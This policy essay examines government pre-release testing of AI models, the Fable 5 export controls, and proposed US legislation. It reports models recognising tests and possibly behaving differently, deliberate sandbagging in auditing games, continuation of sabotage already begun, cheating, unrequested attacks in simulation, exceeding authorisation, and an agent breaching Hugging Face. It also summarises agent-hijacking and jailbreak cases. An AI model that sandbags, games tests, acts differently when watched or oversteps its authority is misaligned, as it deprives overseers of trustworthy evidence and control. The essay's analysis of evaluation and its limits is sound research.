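Testing is harder when the worry is that the model itself might cause harm, rather than a person misusing it. To assess misuse, testers need to be better than human attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. But a misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. Testers would also have to know its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. They can look for these by putting the model in a situation where it could do harm and appears to be unobserved. Harmful behaviour there is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the model may have recognised the test.

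Models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study whose co-authors include two AISI researchers, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary conversations and asked them to tell the two apart. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each company that keeps its models closed, the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent, though they used different transcripts and questions.

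These figures measure how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on how often a model would notice a test unprompted, which assumes the models answered honestly. Some models do raise the subject themselves. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Nayan and colleagues also studied open models and found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving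 differently during it (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026), but they examined behaviour in depth in only one model.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research.

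AISI tested whether four Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. In the 297 scenarios covered by *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, no model started any sabotage. But all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and AISI said the result was not sufficient to conclude that models would never undermine safety work. In a separate test, AISI gave the models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI considers this less direct evidence about real use, since a model may rarely be in that position.

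A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To find out whether testers would notice, one team at AISI prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify those two. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it could train the models further. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that these artificial cases may not resemble real ones. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch.

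No one has shown that released models sandbag spontaneously. CMS, a law firm, summarised AISI's findings after two years of testing and reported no evidence of it. Anthropic also found no explicit case in Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a sufficiently subtle one "could easily go undetected" (quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*). These findings offer only limited reassurance, because AISI's exercise suggests that testers might find no evidence even if some models were sandbagging.

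### Ways to make a pass more informative

Testers who can use a model without its safeguards have an advantage over attackers, who have to get past a closed model's refusals and filters. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this kind of advantage could, in principle, let testers rule out some kinds of misuse. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model, or if the developer releases it for anyone to download. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 than for a closed one. It is also weaker evidence that a hostile state couldn't misuse the model than that an amateur couldn't, since a state may be better than the testers at drawing out the model's capabilities.

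Further training is the most promising answer to sandbagging. In AISI's exercise, training on examples from the test itself restored the models' full performance every time. It also improved the honest models, so a higher score after training did not reliably show which models had been holding back. AISI adds that suitable examples are hard to produce for open-ended tasks and that outside testers often lack the access this training requires. Barnett and Thiergart see a more fundamental limit, because people cannot supply examples of an ability that no human has.

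AISI has also tried to make its tests more like real use. Models were then less able to distinguish ordinary work inside the test environment from real deployment. But AISI found that, when asked, the models could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting on test results well below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart want limits much more conservative than would be needed if tests were reliable. But the right margin is hard to choose. In the buffer overflow example, better tools raised a score fourteenfold, and a margin that large would hold back many harmless models. A smaller margin might not be enough. A company that exceeded its own limit would also have strong commercial reasons to argue that the test was faulty.

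A more modest proposal, made in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), would require developers to publish the assumptions behind a pass as part of the safety case and have outside experts review them. For an existing model, the developer would have to defend three claims: that the testers have considered every route to harm, that a model that fails the harmless stand-in tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have brought out as much of the model's ability as the threat requires.

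Barnett and Thiergart think that developers with enough expertise and access might be able to defend all three claims when the concern is misuse. They don't see how anyone could currently defend them when the concern is a model acting on its own. They would still run the tests for the information, but a developer who couldn't justify the assumptions would have to stop. That demand is part of MIRI's wider policy programme.

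### Whether the argument defeats testing

The argument barely affects a test's positive findings. AISI's testers found a way past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against their malicious requests, and that called for a response whether or not tests can establish upper bounds. Barnett and Thiergart also grant that tests advance the science of AI, help society prepare for its effects and give governments shared evidence to act on. They recommend that independent auditors get the same access to models as developers have.

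A pass cannot prove that a model is safe, but it can be evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the danger if it was there. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%. At a detection rate of 50%, a pass lowers it to about 33%, and at 10%, only to about 47%.

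Testers rarely know this detection rate, but they can often say whether it is likely to be high or low. AISI has better access, more skill and more computing power than an untrained person who might use a closed model to break into a small company. If AISI tries hard to do this and fails, that is fairly good evidence that such a person would fail too. AISI has no comparable advantage in testing whether a model would behave well when it no longer believed anyone was testing it, so a pass on that question is much weaker evidence. A pass is weakest as evidence about harm that could occur during training or internal use, before the outside testers begin.

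AISI claims little more than this. In 2024 it wrote that the science was too young for its evaluations to certify any system as safe. It also said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. From outside MIRI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues that if models can tell when someone is testing them, test performance alone is a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

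People outside the institutes may still read more into a pass than the testers do. After AISI's first two years of tests, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no tested model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By the autumn of 2026, AISI had reported that every model it had checked for cheating had cheated, and that Astra had carried out attacks in simulation without being asked. The later models may have behaved worse, or AISI may have become better at detecting such behaviour. The earlier statement could have been accurate about the tests and still have misled the public about the models.

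## What follows from a result: repairs, release decisions and legal powers

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to act on a test result, so the result's effect depends on how the developer and the government respond. The developer may repair a flaw, or change or delay the release. The government may use the result to prepare its defences, or restrict the model under some other law. All four responses have happened, but an institute's test wasn't always the cause.

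### Repairs

The clearest example of a repair involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found that summer. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI got past those protections by also hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

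CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so OpenAI fixed the flaw only after people had begun using the product. Still, government testers showed that the problem was serious after OpenAI's engineers had dismissed it. The result was also easy to act on, because the attack clearly worked and OpenAI could fix the flaw without making the product worse for its customers.

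Weak safeguards are harder to repair, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company's classifiers block dangerous cyber requests and, by design, some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who finds a minor jailbreak usually gets only harmless material. But a wider margin also blocks more legitimate work, such as debugging, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer can block the successful attacks that an institute reports, but it should expect people to find others.

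### Release decisions

As far as the public record shows, no test by either institute has stopped a release, but the record is incomplete. CAISI doesn't name the unreleased models it tests, and a developer that postponed a launch after a bad result would have little reason to explain the delay. CAISI has also stopped publishing reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause them while the government implemented a new executive order.

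Developers can also release a model after a worrying result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it knew about the model's unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation. The decision may have been reasonable, since clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks and AISI did not publicly ask OpenAI to wait. But the voluntary arrangement did not require OpenAI to show that it was.

The US government may have changed the launch of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit early access to a small group of vetted partners. This is weak evidence that testing affected the launch, because The AZB is a little-known news site and did not connect the request to a CAISI test.

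OpenAI stopped a release in September 2026 because of its own tests. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. AISI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public evidence that this finding influenced OpenAI's decision.

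Internal tests had more effect, which isn't surprising. A company's own staff can test a model throughout its development, and they report to the people who decide on the launch. An institute may get only a few days with a nearly finished model, when the company has already planned its release. But internal testers work for a company that loses money when a launch is delayed, and outsiders usually learn about their findings only if the company or a journalist discloses them.

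### Preparing for a model's arrival

Governments can use a test result even if the developer changes nothing. In the best documented case, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and then gave organisations security advice, although it isn't clear how many followed it.

The American response was larger but harder to trace to a test. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a small group of companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers exploited them. The companies reportedly found thousands of weaknesses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) credits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with raising the alarm about Mythos early and helping to get an executive order on cybersecurity signed. Officials were clearly reacting to what the model could do, but they have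 not said publicly whether they relied on tests by CAISI or AISI, or on Anthropic's own account.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave several agencies 30 days to strengthen their defences. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate how software flaws are found and repairs are distributed. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

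The federal government has also prepared for models that act without instruction. In incident practices published in October, CAISI and two security agencies advised developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the systems that contain them. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assess the risks before a training run or an evaluation, and begin only when their leadership is satisfied. This advice is voluntary and applies well before a release.

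### Executive Order 14409

The June order, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), also created a new route for government testing before release. Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to design it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, but section 3 does not mention CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful role because so much of the government's expertise is there.

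Section 3 requires the agencies to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model performed.

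The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later than the release to partners.

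A draft of the order had allowed 90 days of access. Trump declined to sign it in late May because of concerns about stifling innovation. He signed the final order less than two weeks later, and Davis Wright Tremaine found that the length of access was the only substantive difference between the two. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and a closer look at worrying results, judging by the times AISI has published. A longer period would have given developers more time to repair a flaw and the government more time to test the repair. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order.

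Section 3 attaches no condition to the release of a covered frontier model. If the NSA finds that a model is extremely good at hacking, the developer can still release it on schedule. The section also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Nobody can therefore use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but agencies keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

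Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility of "soft mandates", in which officials use a voluntary review to obtain concessions from a developer. Because the benchmarks are classified, officials could also widen or narrow the set of covered models without telling the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres do some of the assessment, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

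The White House said on 3 August that the agencies had completed the framework on time. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details ahead of a briefing the next day, and that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that only participating companies would receive the details. Companies that weren't invited to the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

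CBS News reported in September that the text was still not public. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for a public definition of a covered frontier model and criteria for choosing trusted partners. The text appears to have remained unpublished as of early December, so outsiders know what the president asked the agencies to design, but they can't check what the agencies produced or whether a developer has kept to it.

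### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department used a different law to impose one on a single company, Anthropic. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

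Researchers at Amazon found the flaw that alarmed officials. Their prompts got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and produce code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

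On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before Anthropic could make the models available to foreign nationals.

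The restriction applied to foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad. It included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. This removed a product from the American market three days after its launch.

#### The legal power

The Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations, which normally control the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter as an "is-informed letter". Such a letter lets the department tell one company that it needs a licence without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

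It isn't settled whether these powers apply to a model that people use over the internet. Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's servers, and foreign users received only its answers. Reddie thinks it is debatable whether existing law clearly treats such access as an export. The main concern in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) is that the government was making policy through enforcement. An agency writing a regulation usually publishes a proposal, and companies can object to it. Here, a private letter could become a precedent before anyone had debated the rule behind it.

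#### Whether the flaw was serious

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special, because less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when it repeated the work with them. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back on sale, but an outside expert supported part of its argument. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted flaws (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

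Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They may also have had other reasons to act. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. The original letter was not public, so outsiders could not tell exactly what officials thought the threat was.

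The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure, because other models could do the same work. The scale would give officials something more specific to argue about than whether a model is safe, though it wouldn't settle every dispute.

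#### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department led two weeks of technical talks that also included the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mills puts the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

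In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The AZB reports that Lutnick's letter committed the company to work with the government on security for future releases and to report malicious use of its models. The department reserved the right to restore the licensing requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

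No public account suggests that a CAISI test led to the controls, but CAISI did take part in the review that ended them. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose weakness had led its own department to restrict the model.

It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether CAISI had tested Fable 5 before the launch. If it had, its testers either missed Amazon's method or did not consider it serious. If it hadn't, almost two years of agreements on testing before release had failed to cover one of the most capable models in the world. Either way, the strongest known action by the American government against a released model began with a warning from another company.

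The episode also shows that the American system is only partly voluntary. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Developers now have reason to think that the government can require them to get its approval at short notice, which may make them more willing to offer models for testing. But they can't know in advance what would satisfy officials, because no public standard governs the decision. Anthropic responded by calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

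### Proposals for compulsory testing

The American AI Security Act would give a government test direct legal consequences. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider set of threats than Executive Order 14409 covers.

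The NSA would have 30 days to finish its review and could extend it once by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by working too slowly. Sixty days would cover even the several weeks that AISI wants after a large jump in capability, if the NSA had enough staff and the developer gave them full access from the first day.

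Gottheimer says that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October that would have NIST set standards for frontier models and then require "continuous" testing by both the government and outside groups. Independent auditors would check that developers had complied. An aide suggested that government experts should handle questions about biological and nuclear weapons, while private testers might be better at finding out whether an agent deceives its operators.

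Continuous testing could catch problems that appear after launch, when developers update their models and users find new ways to misuse them. But Senator Maria Cantwell's framework doesn't yet establish whether a failed test would stop a release. She has not written a bill, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she has left enforcement for later negotiation, with civil and criminal penalties both possible.

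The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies more on reporting and independent audits than on government tests. But it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Under the American AI Security Act, the government would normally intervene later, just before a launch.

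Officials could issue such an order only if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 probably would not have qualified, and most test results would also fall well short of that threshold. The bill would thus let the government respond to an emergency, but it would do little about a model with an ordinary, repairable flaw.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after an incident that meets the bill's definition, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.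 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would cover a similar breach.

The European Union already has compulsory powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the AI Office does not have to test each model first. In this respect the European law resembles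 the FRONTIER Act more than the American AI Security Act, although the Commission can act on risks that are not yet emergencies.

### Prospects in the next Congress

The American bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants a vote on his bill before then. Sponsors of the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president.

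The Democrats' takeover of Congress helps supporters of compulsory testing. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, and Cantwell could become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Mark Warner, who may lead the Intelligence Committee, has proposed a process led by NIST to test and verify models. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models and sees openings for bipartisan agreement, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

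State law is one obstacle. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas it covers. Lieu would reject federal standards that cap what states can require. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep more protective laws, but had not published revised bill text. Republicans may not accept that change. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, so removing the limit on states would take away one of his main reasons to support a bill.

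The administration is also promoting an alternative that needs no new law. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Opponents of legislation can argue that the voluntary approach is working if the companies meet those dates, but a missed deadline would give the new Congress an early example of its weakness.

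Rules on reporting and audits have a better chance of becoming law than a compulsory NSA review, because they have support in both parties and leave most release decisions with the developer. A compulsory review would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. His Commerce Department has shown that it will insist on approving a model when officials are alarmed. But in May Trump declined to sign an order that would have given the government 90 days of access to new models, even though developers could have refused.

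## What each AI safety camp wants testing for

Almost all AI safety camps want some kind of government testing. Like the bills before Congress, they differ most over whether a test should be able to stop a model. Pause advocates hope a test will show when to stop development, while many officials in Washington mainly want to know how good American and Chinese models are at hacking.

### Pause advocates

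PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*, it argues that keeping a dangerous model off the market is not enough. It says no model should be able to copy itself to other machines or make more powerful AI models. Both PauseAI and the testing nonprofit METR worry that either ability could cause a disaster inside a company before any customer had used the model.

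PauseAI wants governments to test models so that the results can trigger a halt to AI development. It complains that some companies run no safety tests, and that the tests others run are neither compulsory nor standardised. It welcomes the growing interest in testing in Britain, the European Union, the United States and China. PauseAI thinks these governments would take an important step towards a global treaty if they used the same benchmarks and agreed on some red lines. When a model crossed a red line, they would stop further development everywhere.

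PauseAI's plan depends heavily on tests that can detect dangerous abilities early, because it wants the halt to begin before those abilities have fully matured. Barnett and Thiergart, who also want development halted, doubt that current tests can do this reliably. PauseAI also sets no score at which a model would cross either line, so governments that agreed on the principle could still argue about whether a particular model had crossed one.

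MIRI, where Barnett and Thiergart did their work, would rely much less on test results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted for MIRI that the United States and China would sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. By 2025, about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had used more than ten times that amount. The treaty would have prohibited training them, so they would not have existed to be tested before release.

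Smaller training runs could go ahead under supervision. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, data and expected use of computation to a new international body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The body could examine the model at checkpoints and pause training if it found something alarming.

The international body could also test new models to decide whether the limits on training computation were still low enough. If models trained with little computation proved dangerous, it could lower the limit for everyone. In an emergency, its director could lower the limit for up to thirty days before the American and Chinese governments had to agree. A bad result would therefore restrict all future training, while under most other proposals it affects only the model that failed. Test details would stay secret by default.

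MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the two countries first track their own AI hardware and research, then periodically tell each other what their most consequential systems can do. Tests by an institute such as CAISI could supply some of that information.

ControlAI, another campaign group, would turn the existing institutes into regulators. Its brief for British politicians, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes that AISI should license any company that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Large data centres and anyone building a product on a licensed model would also need a licence. A board within the regulator could order a model to be shut down. The brief claims that the British government has already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. By August 2026 this had not happened. eWeek's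 *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the minister responsible was still defending voluntary testing, though he would not rule out a law.

ControlAI's American brief, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, dates from before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name. The brief proposes moving the institute out of the Commerce Department and putting it under Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties. Fees from AI companies could fund the regulator, which would give it a financial tie to the industry. But the companies could not take their business elsewhere, as a private testing firm's customers can.

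In both briefs, ControlAI would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems. The British brief adds that nobody should develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case. A licensed company could continue to train larger models within those limits, so ControlAI's scheme resembles responsible scaling with a fixed ceiling. MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the size at which ControlAI would require a licence, so the two groups disagree about existing models as well as superintelligence.

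In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter does not show which testing schemes proposed since then the institute would accept.

### Conditional-scaling advocates

This camp wants test results to determine a model's safeguards, but the large developers disagree about who should do the testing and whether the government could enforce the result.

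Anthropic has asked for the most extensive government powers. On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models, its chief executive, Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he complained that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He wrote that the government should be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model failed a compulsory test (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

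The *Advanced AI Framework*, the policy document that accompanied the essay, was more tentative. In it, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers should test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the developer's unredacted risk reports and most capable models and could publish any disagreement. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do this work, and thinks government testers might eventually replace private ones.

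Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks whichever evaluator will ask the least of it. It suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It offers only a range of options for what should happen when a model fails. An agency might fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one option, officials who thought a model dangerous would still have to allow its release if an independent evaluator had properly reviewed and passed it.

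By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a narrower power to block models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described its terms, which Politico had first reported. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other department could suspend a model.

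Amodei asked for much more on 30 November, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his latest proposal. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests. The government could block a model's deployment or stop its training if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, though Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

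The October draft and the November proposal are hard to reconcile, and a lawmaker would reach different conclusions about what Anthropic supports depending on which one they read. The draft would override some state laws, for example, while Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Anthropic may have written the draft for the Congress it faced in October, and the November elections may have made a stronger law seem possible.

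OpenAI also wants compulsory testing, but it would not let CAISI block a release. It published its plan on 2 June, and Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI argues that the government has classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that no company can match. It wants officials to use this knowledge to decide whether the country needs more safeguards or other precautions.

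Under OpenAI's plan, most of the pressure on developers would come from rules other than the compulsory test. Developers would have to publish their safety reports and undergo annual audits, and they would be liable for severe harm. Khan points out that the plan states the liability rule only as a principle, although that rule would give the other duties their consequences. She also thinks the test would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, which would be difficult on its present budget.

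OpenAI wants CAISI to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but Khan also notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure it. One of PauseAI's red lines has the same problem. Khan warns that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal tests are ready, leaving developers with fewer duties than they have now.

Google DeepMind's position is much harder to establish. Its agreement with CAISI shows that it will let the government test its models on voluntary terms, but this isn't evidence that it would support a law requiring such tests, let alone one allowing officials to block a release.

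#### What individual researchers want

Researchers who share the developers' concern with safeguards often disagree with the developers' proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Khan would consider leaving out private evaluators. She suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

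Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in December that Congress should start by funding the American centre properly. He suggested putting the money into a bill the president could hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. He also wants Congress to question company staff under oath, including about whether any company has run a safety test with results too embarrassing to publish.

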